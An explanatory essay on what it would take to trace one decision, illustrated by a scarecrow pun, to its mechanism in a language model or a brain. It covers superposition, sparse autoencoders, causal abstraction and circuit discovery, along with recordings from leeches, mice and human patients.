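# What it would take to trace a single decision to its mechanism in a brain or a neural network

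## The question, illustrated by a joke

A mechanistic explanation of a decision identifies the parts of a brain or an artificial neural network that produced one particular act and describes how they worked together. Neuroscientists look for such explanations in animals and people. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for them in artificial networks, trying to work out from the numbers inside a trained network how it gets from input to output. Both fields have found many parts whose activity correlates with some memory, perception or emotion. But explaining a whole act, from the first cue to the last word, takes much more, even when the act is very small.

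Suppose someone tells this joke: "Why did the scarecrow win an award? Because he was outstanding in his field." An account of how a person or a language model produced the punchline would need to fill in roughly these steps. "Scarecrow" brings up the memory that scarecrows stand in fields, and "award" brings up excellence by association. Both lead to a phrase with two readings, since one can be outstanding in a profession or out standing in a meadow. The goal of amusing the listener favours that phrase over a serious answer, such as that this scarecrow kept the most crows off the wheat, and the teller says it. If the teller also came up with the question, the order may partly reverse, with the scarecrow chosen because the punchline needs one.

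Linguists have described the middle of this sequence fairly well. Victor Raskin's 1985 theory, as *RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) summarises it, treats a joke as two partly compatible scripts laid over each other, with a punchline that switches between them. Kao, Levy and Goodman studied 435 sentences in 2016 and found, according to the summary in the online library Linglib, that both meanings of a pun must be plausible and that different parts of the sentence must support them, as "scarecrow" and "award" do here. The double meaning makes the joke possible, but it doesn't explain why a speaker picks this joke over another. *Jokes Aside* (2026) trained four statistical models to predict how funny people found a joke from four measures of how its two meanings relate. The predictions were poor, perhaps because the jokes were of such different kinds.

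The sequence may also never happen, because the speaker may know the joke by heart. In *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) asked the January 2023 version of ChatGPT for a joke 1,008 times. The scarecrow joke was the most common answer, appearing 140 times. Twenty-five jokes made up over 90% of the answers, and an ordinary internet search finds all of them. Some of the other answers combined parts of different jokes. One answer had a man put his watch in a blender to make time fly, and another had him put his money in the blender for the same reason, which lost the pun.

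Changing the set-up would help to separate reciting from composing. If a cow replaces the scarecrow, a speaker who builds the line from its two meanings can still use it, because cows stand in fields too. If a lighthouse keeper replaces the scarecrow, or a parking fine replaces the award, one of the meanings loses its support, so that speaker should drop the line. A speaker who is reciting would respond to the wording instead. They might give the punchline after the lighthouse keeper because the rest of the question is familiar, or omit it after the cow because the question no longer is.

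Jentzsch and Kersting ran this kind of test on ChatGPT, which classed all 25 original jokes as jokes. It classed somewhat under half as jokes when the wordplay was removed but the odd character remained, and none when the award-winning scarecrow was replaced by an everyday figure such as a scientist. In *Pun Unintended*, Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025) found that replacing a pun's key word with a random one ("ukulele" for "attention") often misled the language models of 2024 and early 2025. They also trained a small classifier on a standard collection of puns. It scored 92.5 out of 100 on other puns from that collection but 64.0 on newly gathered ones, apparently because the old collection contained many recurring templates. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these systems, but the method still applies. It can show what kind of process is at work, but not where in the network it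 happens. A speaker may also do some of both, recalling a template and checking that it fits.

### What a trace has to show

The joke yields five demands on any trace of a decision.

1. Name the parts: the neurons, or patterns across many neurons, that carried the scarecrow, the field, the excellence and the want to amuse.
2. Say what each part encodes, in general and not just during this joke.
3. Say how the parts acted on one another. "Award" might have raised "outstanding" through the idea of excellence, or directly, as one word that often follows another.
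4. Predict what happens if one part changes. With the memory of standing in fields switched off, the pun should give way to some other answer.
5. Leave little unexplained. If the named parts supply a tenth of the push towards "outstanding", the real reason may lie in the other nine tenths.

In an interview with Persuasion, the computer scientist David Bau reduces the study of networks to two questions, what information a network contains and what information it uses. The fourth demand addresses the second question, because a network can contain the fact that scarecrows stand in fields without using it to produce the punchline.

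Even the second demand is harder than it looks. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of the insides of language models, lists a neuron in the small model Llama 3.1 8B with three alternative descriptions: punctuation, jokes that involve wordplay, and the punchline of a stock joke about a bicycle that cannot stand up because it is "two-tired". The neuron could help compose a new pun if the wordplay description is right, but is part of a memorised text if the punchline description is right.

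A desire, in a working sense that fits both brains and networks, is an internal state that favours an outcome and leads to different actions in different situations for the sake of that outcome. A state that only makes puns more likely would not qualify, but one that leads to a pun for a child, an impression for a friend and a second attempt when nobody laughs would.

### How a language model produces a word

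Artificial networks have one great advantage over brains for tracing a decision to its mechanism. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that researchers can record every neuron in the network at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input they like.

Llama 3.1 405B is a usable example because Meta published the numbers inside it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe the model in *A Full Description of an LLM*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, a companion to their 2025 book on the dangers of AI. The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 128,256. It then looks up a list of 16,384 numbers for each token. These lists pass through 126 layers, each of which adjusts them slightly in two steps.

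The first step is attention, which moves information between tokens. Each token has queries, which the model compares with the keys of the tokens up to that point. Queries and keys are short lists of numbers. Suppose a query is (−1, 1, −2) and the keys at two earlier tokens are (1, 2, −1) and (−2, 1, 1). Multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results gives a match of 3 for the first key and 1 for the second. The model then turns the matches into shares on an exponential scale. If we use powers of two for simplicity, the matches become 8 and 2, so the first token supplies 80% of the information that moves forward and the second supplies 20%. This is how information about "scarecrow" can reach the place where the punchline is forming.

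The second step works on each token separately. It expands the 16,384 numbers to 53,248, transforms them and compresses them again. The units in the wide middle stage are the model's neurons. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A simple program picks one, and the computation starts again with that token added to the text. Each token in a punchline is therefore a separate decision, and what made "outstanding" likely may differ from what made "field" likely once "outstanding in his" was on the page.

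The model's 405 billion weights determine how strongly one unit affects another. Training set them through small adjustments, over 15.6 trillion tokens of text, that made the true next token more probable. The activations are the values the units take while the model processes an input, and they differ from one input to the next. Anyone with the model can read both the weights and the activations. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that researchers can see all of these numbers but don't know what any of them mean.

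In one sense, then, the arithmetic is already a complete explanation of the joke, with some 810 trillion operations for a text of a thousand tokens, but it is at the wrong level. If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* compares it to lecturing on quantum fields when someone asks how the gears work in a car's differential, which lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds.

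### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Single neurons are usually the wrong units for tracing a decision to its mechanism. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity in one or more neurons that stand for something a person can name. The leading explanation for why single neurons respond to unrelated things is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern that overlaps with others.

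The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a simple picture with three neurons, in which 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Neuron 1 alone then tells an observer very little. If activations can also be negative, three neurons have room for a fourth concept:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| scarecrow | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| award | 1 | −1 | −1 |
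| field | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| salad | −1 | −1 | 1 |

You read a concept by multiplying each number in its row by the matching activation, adding the products, and ignoring negative results. When only "scarecrow" is active, its row gives 3 and the others give −1. When "scarecrow" and "award" are both active, the activations add up to (2, 0, 0). Their rows then give 2 and the others give −2, so the readings still identify the right concepts, but the signal has weakened from 3 to 2. When all four concepts are active, the activations cancel to (0, 0, 0), the same as when no concept is active.

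How many features a network can represent depends partly on how rare they are. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained tiny networks to pass five features of differing importance through two dimensions. When the features were usually present together, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes another of these experiments, with 400 features and 30 neurons, in which the network packed as many as eight features into three neurons. This packing causes interference, in which one active feature looks like faint activity in others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that rare features are the natural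 candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions. Scarecrows are rare in most text, so a scarecrow feature would be a natural candidate.

The usual tool for undoing superposition is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a few active features out of a large dictionary. In symbols,

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where x is the list of activations, b a constant offset, each d the direction of one feature, and each f the strength of that feature on this input, nearly always zero. Training penalises errors in rebuilding x, and it also penalises activity among the features, which keeps the description short. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a dictionary typically has 16 to 128 times as many entries as the list it rewrites has numbers. For Llama's 16,384 that would mean between 262,144 and about 2.1 million.

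Bricken and colleagues tried this on a one-layer model with 512 neurons, using 8 billion recorded activations and dictionaries of up to 131,072 features. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature and 98% of those that activated it strongly. Subtracting the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic script. The neuron that tracked the feature best responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so examining neurons one at a time would have missed the feature. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a closely matching feature. These results are good evidence of what this one feature encodes and what changes without it.

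The method does not guarantee that the dictionary has the right entries. In the table above, "scarecrow" plus "award" came to (2, 0, 0). A dictionary could describe the same activations with one entry, "award-winning scarecrow", pointing along the first neuron, and the pressure towards short descriptions would favour it. Two entries would fit a model that is composing the joke, while one would fit a model that has memorised it, and we cannot tell which is right from this activation alone. Problems of this kind have reduced the early enthusiasm. According to Astral Codex Ten, by 2024 and 2025 teams mapping the same model were getting different maps, and a feature that supposedly meant "God" might fire on any vaguely awe-inspiring text. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) still finds mixed meanings and redundancy hidden in such dictionaries, and argues for judging features as a set, whereas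 earlier work judged them one by one. Much of the field still uses features, including in attribution graphs, which chart how features raised or lowered one another's activation on a single prompt.

### The Deep Blue standard

Yudkowsky and Soares hold the field to a stricter standard. IBM's Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, also contained a great many numbers and generated more as it ran. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, they write that its engineers could have explained everything each number meant, sure that it meant "nothing else", and could have predicted with some confidence what changing it would do. Linking a number to a concept is a much weaker achievement, closer to a biochemist's suspicion that some protein has to do with Parkinson's disease.

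Yudkowsky and Soares also distinguish what an AI is thinking from why it is thinking that. Interpretability mostly studies activations, which bear on the first question. For the joke, it might show that features for fields and for excellence were active just before "outstanding". The second question, which they consider harder, is what in the network's weights makes a scarecrow and an award lead to that word.

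In late 2024, the research lab Transluce asked a small Llama model which is bigger, 9.9 or 9.11, and it answered 9.11. Transluce's automatic summaries linked some of the most active neurons to the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. In dates and verses, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the neurons for dates and verses, the model answered correctly. They had identified a set of neurons and corrected one decision by intervening on them, but this good result still doesn't give the full meaning of any single neuron. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but remarked that the same fix would have been trivial in a five-line program.

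In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares guessed that interpretability had covered somewhere from 1/50th to 1/5,000th of the distance to a science that could handle AI's major problems, which is a bigger job than explaining one punchline. Nanda agrees that the hope of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out", but thinks partial understanding is still useful, much as biology is useful without a complete account of any organism. A trace of the scarecrow joke could leave out any part of the system that didn't contribute to it. But it would need data from beyond the joke, because what a part encodes depends on when else it is active. To check a single feature for Arabic script, Bricken and colleagues compared its activity with where the script appeared across 40 million tokens.

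## Theory: when an explanation of one decision is correct, and whether it is the only one

For philosophers of science, explaining something by its mechanism means naming the parts that produce it, saying what each part does and showing how the parts are organised. For a heartbeat, that means naming the heart's chambers and valves, saying which contract and which open, and giving the order. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) want explanations of neural networks to have the same form, with no unexplained gap between cause and effect.

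"The teller wanted a laugh" doesn't have this form, because it gives the purpose of the scarecrow joke but doesn't explain how that purpose affected the choice of words. The observation that "outstanding" often follows "award" doesn't have it either, because it is only a correlation. In a network, the parts are neurons or features. Researchers call a set of these parts, along with the connections between them, a circuit when together they carry out a piece of behaviour.

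### How a complete account can be at the wrong level

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a machine that processes information. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why. For the joke, that might be finding a phrase that suits both an award and a scarecrow and will amuse the listener. The algorithmic level covers the representations and the steps, such as collecting phrases of praise, collecting phrases about fields, and picking one on both lists. The implementation level covers the physical process, which is neurons firing in a person and chips doing arithmetic in a language model.

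The arithmetic inside a model like Llama belongs to the implementation level, so a neuron-by-neuron account of the joke could predict every activation and still be at the wrong level. If the joke were about a cow instead of a scarecrow, nearly every number would change, and a reader couldn't tell from the two lists of numbers that the model had done the same thing both times.

An algorithmic account would show it, but that account is a hypothesis about what the numbers stand for and can be wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from Harding (2023) for saying that some activity represents a field. The activity has to carry information about whether there is a field, and the network has to use that information, as in Bau's two questions. The activity also has to be able to misrepresent, so that transplanting it into a sentence without a field makes the network more likely to respond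 as if there were one.

### A test by transplant

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) used transplants of this kind to test whole algorithms. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a quantity in the algorithm always has the same effect on the answer as changing the matching activity in the network. A researcher changes the activity with an interchange intervention, which means running the network on a second input, copying the activity at one site, and pasting it into the same site while the network processes the first input.

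Suppose a network adds three digits, a, b and c, and we suspect that one group of neurons holds a + b. On the input (1, 2, 3) the network answers 6. We run it on (4, 5, 7), copy the group's activity and paste it into the run on (1, 2, 3). If the group holds a + b, we have pasted in 9, and the network adds the original c, which is 3, and answers 12. If the group holds b + c, we have pasted in 12, and the network adds the original a, which is 1, and answers 13.

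The second input needs some care. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with (4, 5, 6), for which both hypotheses predict 12. Even (4, 5, 7) cannot tell b + c from a + c, though (4, 7, 9) can:

| What the group holds | Answer after pasting from (4, 5, 6) | From (4, 5, 7) | From (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| b + c | 12 | 13 | 17 |
| a + c | 12 | 13 | 15 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 16 | 20 |
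| nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 | 6 |

One swap can refute a hypothesis but cannot establish it, so Geiger and colleagues require the algorithm and the network to agree for every pair of inputs. If each input is three digits, there are a million pairs. In larger networks, researchers test a sample of pairs and report the share of swaps on which the two agree, called interchange intervention accuracy.

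This measure can show that a network doesn't follow the proposed algorithm even when all its answers are correct. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that gives the right answer on all four possible inputs to a logic problem. The proposed algorithm has two intermediate quantities, and each can be swapped between 16 ordered pairs of inputs, which makes 32 possible swaps. The network's output differs from the algorithm's on six of them, so the accuracy is 81.25%.

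*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) reports the adding experiment on a real language model. Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, until it could add three numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly. Up to layer 4, they could locate each of the three numbers separately. At layer 11 they could locate only the full sum. Between those layers, the hypothesis that the model had already added the first two numbers fitted better than the other pairings, probably because the model processes text from left to right, so the third number can't affect how it processes the second. But this hypothesis fitted only some of the swaps. They concluded that these layers hold different quantities for different inputs, and they got a better fit by letting the algorithm vary with the input. An explanation that is right for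 a network in general may therefore be wrong for a particular input, such as one sum or one joke.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Researchers judge a proposed circuit by three standards. A circuit is faithful to the degree that it matches what the network computes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires only the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which also requires the same intermediate steps. A circuit is complete if it includes everything the network uses for the behaviour. Researchers can test this by damaging the same parts in the circuit and in the whole network and checking whether the two still agree. A circuit is minimal if removing any part would break it. A minimal circuit need not be the smallest one in the network, since another circuit might do the same job with fewer parts.

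The whole network is always faithful and complete, which is why minimality matters. But a minimal circuit can easily be incomplete. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows this with a small system whose input X is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. In the joke, X could be the word "award", A the idea of excellence, and B a tendency to follow "award" with "outstanding". Either A or B is enough to produce "outstanding".

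If a researcher switches off only A or only B, the output stays the same because the other part still supplies it. Testing one part at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters, although switching off both removes the word. Looking for a minimal circuit leads to a different mistake. A and B each reproduce the behaviour perfectly alone, so the researcher would report whichever they happened to find. To avoid these mistakes, the researcher can compare each candidate circuit with the full system while interfering with single parts. When A is off, the circuit containing only A stops working but the full system doesn't. Only the circuit with both parts matches the full system in every case.

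It also helps to run the experiment in reverse, starting from an input without "award" and pasting in A's activity from an input with it. "Outstanding" now appears, which shows that A is a cause. But the reverse experiment can miss causes when the output needs both parts, because restoring only one has no effect, while damaging either one breaks the behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes this pattern for chains of parts that all have to work, where damaging parts reveals all of them but restoring parts reveals only the output.

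Knowing the complete circuit isn't enough to determine what caused a particular decision. Suppose the model still tells the joke after a researcher switches off component A. A and component B may both have been active originally, each sufficient to cause the joke. Or B may be a backup that became active only after A was switched off, in which case A was the only cause. To tell these cases apart, the researcher has to check whether B was active in the original, undisturbed run, which is easy in an artificial network but rarely possible in a brain.

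### How many explanations can fit

Some explanations of the same decision can all be correct because they describe it at different levels. But "it computes a + b first" and "it computes b + c first" are rivals, and we can hope that a good enough test would rule one out.

Méloux and colleagues (2025) tested this in networks small enough to try every candidate. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, they trained the networks on simple logical functions and found several circuits in a single network that made no errors, several interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that passed the causal test. So there was no unique answer, whether they started from a circuit and worked out what it does or started from an algorithm and looked for where it runs. The result doesn't show how common the problem is in large networks trained on varied text. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique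 and Transferable?* (2026) looked at small groups of neurons in existing language models and found that alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

We should expect a large network to contain several circuits that are each enough to produce the same decision. Suppose that six parts push towards "outstanding" with strengths 5, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1, and that the model produces the word whenever the total is above 8. The two strongest parts total 9, so they are enough. The other four also total 9, so they form a second circuit that shares no parts with the first. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves a general version of this. The number of possible circuits grows so quickly with the size of the network that many of them are bound to have nearly the same effect, and if the winning answer has some margin over the runner-up, they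 all produce it.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a small circuit that works by itself, but less so for someone who wants to know what happened on one occasion. In the example, all six parts contributed, for a total of 18. A list of all six with their strengths would be the full account, though longer than people hope for.

Single neurons are usually the wrong units for matching activity to quantities, so researchers look for directions across many neurons. They use a linear map to rotate the activations into new coordinates, then swap some of those coordinates. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if researchers may use any reversible map, however complicated, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs the task.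 Researchers could use one map to show that the adding network computes a + b first and another to show that it computes b + c first, and both would get perfect scores.

The proof relies on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
- Every layer preserves all the information about the input.
- At every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
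- The network performs the task correctly.

Roughly, a complicated enough map can carry out the algorithm in the network's place by recovering the whole input from the activations, working out what the algorithm would answer after a swap, and returning activations that make the network give that answer.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be found in practice. They used Pythia, a family of small language models, and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm finds the repeated name and answers with the other one. With a flexible map, it perfectly fitted untrained models of every size, even though they had random weights and could not do the task. This result goes further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

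The false explanations failed when Sutter and colleagues fitted a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. It also doesn't apply to linear maps, which most researchers use. However, *Parasite Features* (2026) finds that some linear maps can also mislead, because they combine causally unrelated features into an imitation of the quantity the researcher was looking for. With one of the more flexible maps, the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

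Philosophers had already raised this problem. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object carries out almost any computation, because one can always invent a way to pair the object's states with the program's steps. The usual response, according to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), was to require that the pairing also hold under interventions. Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that one version of this requirement isn't enough, and that the pairing must also be simple, or at least work on cases that weren't used to construct it. There is no agreed way to decide how simple it must be.

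### The cost of finding a circuit

Even if there is a good circuit, finding it may take too long. Llama 3.1 405B has about 6.7 million neurons, and the number of ways to choose some of them has about two million digits, far too many to try them all. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that finding a circuit below a given size that reproduces a network's output on one input is NP-complete. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem in a time that stays manageable as the problem grows, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The problem remains hard even if the network has few layers, or if a circuit close to the smallest is acceptable. Finding a circuit that works on every possible input is harder still.

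Some more modest searches are feasible. One can quickly find a working circuit and identify one neuron in it that the circuit needs. If neurons are removed from the network one after another, some removal must break it, because the full network gives the answer and the empty one doesn't. The neurons left just before that removal are a working circuit, although many of them may be superfluous. Adolfi and colleagues suspect that popular automatic methods, which remove one component at a time, find circuits like this rather than truly minimal ones. One can also check a short list of candidates for hidden backups by switching off every combination of them. With 20 candidates there are about a million combinations, which is a lot of runs but still feasible.

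These are worst-case results. If the standard belief about NP-complete problems is right, no method can be quick for all networks, but a particular trained network could still be easy. Engineers regularly solve large NP-complete problems in scheduling and chip design because the cases they meet have helpful structure. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have such structure too, but they think the evidence so far is against it. The results also concern multilayer perceptrons, which have no attention and are like the second step in each layer of a language model. Even if finding a small circuit for a single decision is hard, one run is enough to check that a proposed circuit gives the same output.

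### Are trained networks easier to understand?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a reason to hope so. A network that does well on new inputs must have picked up regularities in its training data, and anything with regularities can be described more briefly than by listing all its numbers. Understanding something often means having a short description of it. In the strong version of their principle of explanatory optimism, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of such a system, given enough time and good tools, while in the weak version they can understand most of it. They present the principle as a conjecture that must hold for interpretability to succeed, and give no argument that it is true.

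The doubtful step is assuming that a short explanation will be understandable. They themselves point out that a compressed file is shorter than the original and no easier to read. A network might also rely on what they call alien concepts, which matter for its behaviour but cannot be translated into human terms.

The experiments on names and sums offer a partial test. Sutter and colleagues followed their largest Pythia model, with 410 million weights, through its training. At first, only their most complicated maps could fit the algorithm to the model. Later, simpler maps were enough, and the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's ability. An optimist would predict this, since learning the task seems to have made the relevant information easier to find. But the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so part of its success may have come from the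 map itself. The results for GPT-2's sums are less encouraging. Although the task is very regular and the model performed it perfectly, the only algorithm that fitted all its middle layers was the trivial one that adds the three numbers in a single step, which leaves out how the model builds up the sum.

The weak version of the principle is little help with a single decision, because that decision may belong to the part that nobody understands. The argument from regularities also doesn't cover what the network has memorised. If a model has memorised the scarecrow joke, the correct explanation may be that a familiar question set off a stored reply. A researcher who expected to find a search for double meanings, and who used a flexible enough map, could find one even if it wasn't there.

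## Recordings from brains: from a leech's choice to a comedian's caption

Tracing a decision in a brain is hard for two reasons. Researchers can record only some of the neurons involved and can rarely change them, and even a full recording doesn't explain how the activity produced the decision. Better electrodes would help with the first problem but might not help with the second. Small animals are a good place to start, since researchers can reach a large share of their neurons.

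### A leech swims or crawls

When something touches a leech near its tail, the leech usually swims or crawls away, and it tends to swim in deep water and crawl in shallow water. Briggman, Abarbanel and Kristan studied this choice in 2005, and the review *Neural circuits controlling behavior and autonomic functions in medicinal leeches* describes their experiment. They removed the nerve cord from the animal. Most of the cord is a chain of 21 nearly identical clusters, called ganglia, with about 400 neurons each. Using voltage-sensitive dyes, they recorded almost every neuron on the underside of one ganglion at once, which is less than half of its cells. When they stimulated a nerve, the cord produced the signals for swimming about half the time and for crawling the other half.

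Since the same kind of stimulus could lead to either movement, the difference had to come largely from the state of the cord. A small group of neurons whose activity varied together showed which movement was coming, on average 290 milliseconds earlier than any single neuron did. Exciting one member of this group, cell 208, made crawling more likely, and inhibiting it made swimming more likely. Another neuron, cell 204, distinguished the two movements only later, and the review concludes that it carries out a decision the early group has already made.

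This is a good partial trace because it identifies cells and their order, and an intervention confirmed that one of them affects the choice. But changing cell 208 only shifted the odds, so other cells must contribute. The effect was also surprising. Researchers first knew cell 208 as part of the circuit that generates the swimming rhythm, which would suggest that exciting it favours swimming. The experiment also doesn't explain why the early group favoured a swim one time and a crawl the next.

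Later work reduced the access problem. *Anatomy and activity patterns in a multifunctional motor neuron* describes imaging both sides of a ganglion in one adult leech during swimming, crawling and bending, and combining the recordings with the same animal's anatomy. One ganglion contains the whole path from sensation to movement, so it is a reasonable stand-in for a complete nervous system. The anatomy lets researchers check whether a cell that becomes active early connects to the cells it seems to drive.

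### Wiring diagrams

A wiring diagram shows which neurons can influence which others. Researchers have had one for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, since 1986, but they still don't fully know how a worm searching for food decides to turn. *C. elegans foraging as a model* attributes this to the difficulty of watching and changing neurons for long enough. Much of the evidence came from mutants, worms with particular cells destroyed, and worms that couldn't turn because researchers had to hold them still. With newer methods, researchers can follow a moving worm and use light to control the neurons involved.

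Wiring diagrams have been more directly useful in the fruit fly. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used a wiring diagram of the adult fly's brain, which has more than 100,000 neurons, to build a simulation with very simple neurons. When they activated the simulated cells that taste sugar, the simulation predicted which other cells would respond and which ones the fly needs to start feeding. Experiments on living flies supported these predictions. But feeding in response to sugar is close to a reflex, and a choice between two foods would be a harder test.

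In 2025, the MICrONS project reported a wiring map of about a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex. The project had first recorded some 75,000 neurons there while the mouse watched videos, so researchers can compare what a neuron responds to with what it connects to. But the mouse was not given a decision to make, and the map leaves out most of its brain.

Whole-brain imaging is easier in young fish, which are small and transparent. Abby Olena reported in *The Scientist* on an experiment with eight-day-old zebrafish, which had to move their tails in one direction to escape something unpleasant. The researchers could predict the timing and direction of a movement 10 seconds ahead from images of large parts of the brain. A prediction that early may reflect a lasting preference for one side, formed before the fish responded to anything in that trial. Testing whether the brain activity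 caused the movement would require changing that activity, as Briggman and colleagues did with cell 208.

### A mouse turns a wheel

*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey of a mammal's decisions. A pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and a mouse had to turn a wheel with its front paws to bring the pattern to the centre. A correct turn earned a drop of water, and a wrong turn triggered a burst of noise and a pause. For stretches of 20 to 100 trials, the pattern appeared on one side 80% of the time, so the mice could do better than chance even when the screen was blank. They earned a reward on 58.7% of the blank trials and chose correctly on 81.4% of trials overall.

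Twelve laboratories inserted 699 probes into 139 mice and recorded activity in 279 brain areas without changing it. They detected 621,733 units, many of them mixtures of several neurons, and clearly isolated 75,708 single neurons.

Information about which side the pattern was on reached the visual part of the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, after about 34 milliseconds, the primary visual cortex after about 42, and parts of the midbrain and hindbrain after 100 to 120. Signals about the coming choice were much more widespread. In the last 100 milliseconds before the wheel moved, the activity of 4% of all neurons correlated with the direction of the turn, even after Meshulam and colleagues controlled for what was on the screen, while only 0.5% of neurons responded to the side of the pattern. Some of the earliest choice signals appeared at almost the same time in the thalamus and the cortex,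 and some of the strongest were in the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum. Meshulam and colleagues conclude that no small set of brain systems handles the task alone.

The choice need not depend on every area that carries a signal about it. When one area sends a command to move, others may receive a copy, and a recording would show the signal in all of them. Meshulam and colleagues note that when earlier researchers silenced areas that seemed to play a role in a decision, behaviour sometimes changed little. This could mean that the silenced area wasn't needed, or that another area acted as a backup.

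The map also doesn't contain a complete record of any one decision. Most sessions used two probes, which together isolated around 200 of the roughly 70 million neurons in a mouse's brain. Meshulam and colleagues combined hundreds of sessions, each with hundreds of trials, from mice that turned the wheel in different ways, some with both paws and some with one. The result describes what tends to happen when mice make this choice, but any single turn of the wheel may have differed. Most of the activity the researchers recorded was also unrelated to anything they measured about the task.

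Researchers are working on these gaps. *Inpainting the Neural Picture* uses 20 of the mice to train a method that estimates activity in areas without a probe, and tests it by hiding the recordings from an area that had one. *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication* (Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that can record from four times as many sites at once as its predecessor. Using two of these probes, the team followed movement signals across more than 20 regions in mice that had learned complex sequences of licks. Simultaneous recording is the bigger step towards tracing a single decision, because an estimate based on other animals and trials may miss whatever was unusual about that decision.

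### A person remembers a picture

Recordings from single neurons in people are rare and usually depend on patients with severe epilepsy, whose doctors implant electrodes to find where seizures begin. According to The Transmitter's *Single-neuron recordings are helping to unravel complexities of human cognition*, leading researcher Florian Mormann had recruited just 110 participants in 14 years.

Minxha, Adolphs and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen such patients in *Flexible recruitment of memory-based choice representations by the human medial frontal cortex*. The patients looked at pictures of faces, monkeys, fruit and cars. In some blocks they had to say whether they had seen the picture before, and in others whether it belonged to a category such as fruit. They answered yes or no by pressing a button or moving their eyes. The researchers recorded 1,430 neurons over 33 sessions, about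 43 per session, without stimulating any of them.

Some neurons in the hippocampus and amygdala, deep in the temporal lobes, signalled whether a picture was familiar, and did so about equally well whichever question the patient was answering. The answer itself was clearest in the medial frontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. A decoder could distinguish yes from no 89% of the time using neurons there, compared with 68% using neurons in the hippocampus and amygdala.

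Two further tests helped clarify what the frontal neurons encoded. Minxha and colleagues trained a decoder on memory trials, half of them correct and half mistakes. Frontal activity predicted the patient's answer but not whether the patient had actually seen the picture before. A decoder trained on answers given by button press also worked for answers given by eye movement, so it wasn't simply detecting a command to the hand. But a decoder trained on the memory question failed on the category question, so "yes, I've seen it" and "yes, it's a fruit" evidently had different patterns of activity.

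Frontal neurons also tended to fire in step with slow rhythms in the hippocampus and amygdala, more so in the memory task. Among the neurons that signalled choices, this coordination was stronger when patients recognised an old picture than when they had forgotten it. The coordination could plausibly help memory inform the decision, but the experiment can't show that blocking it would change the answer.

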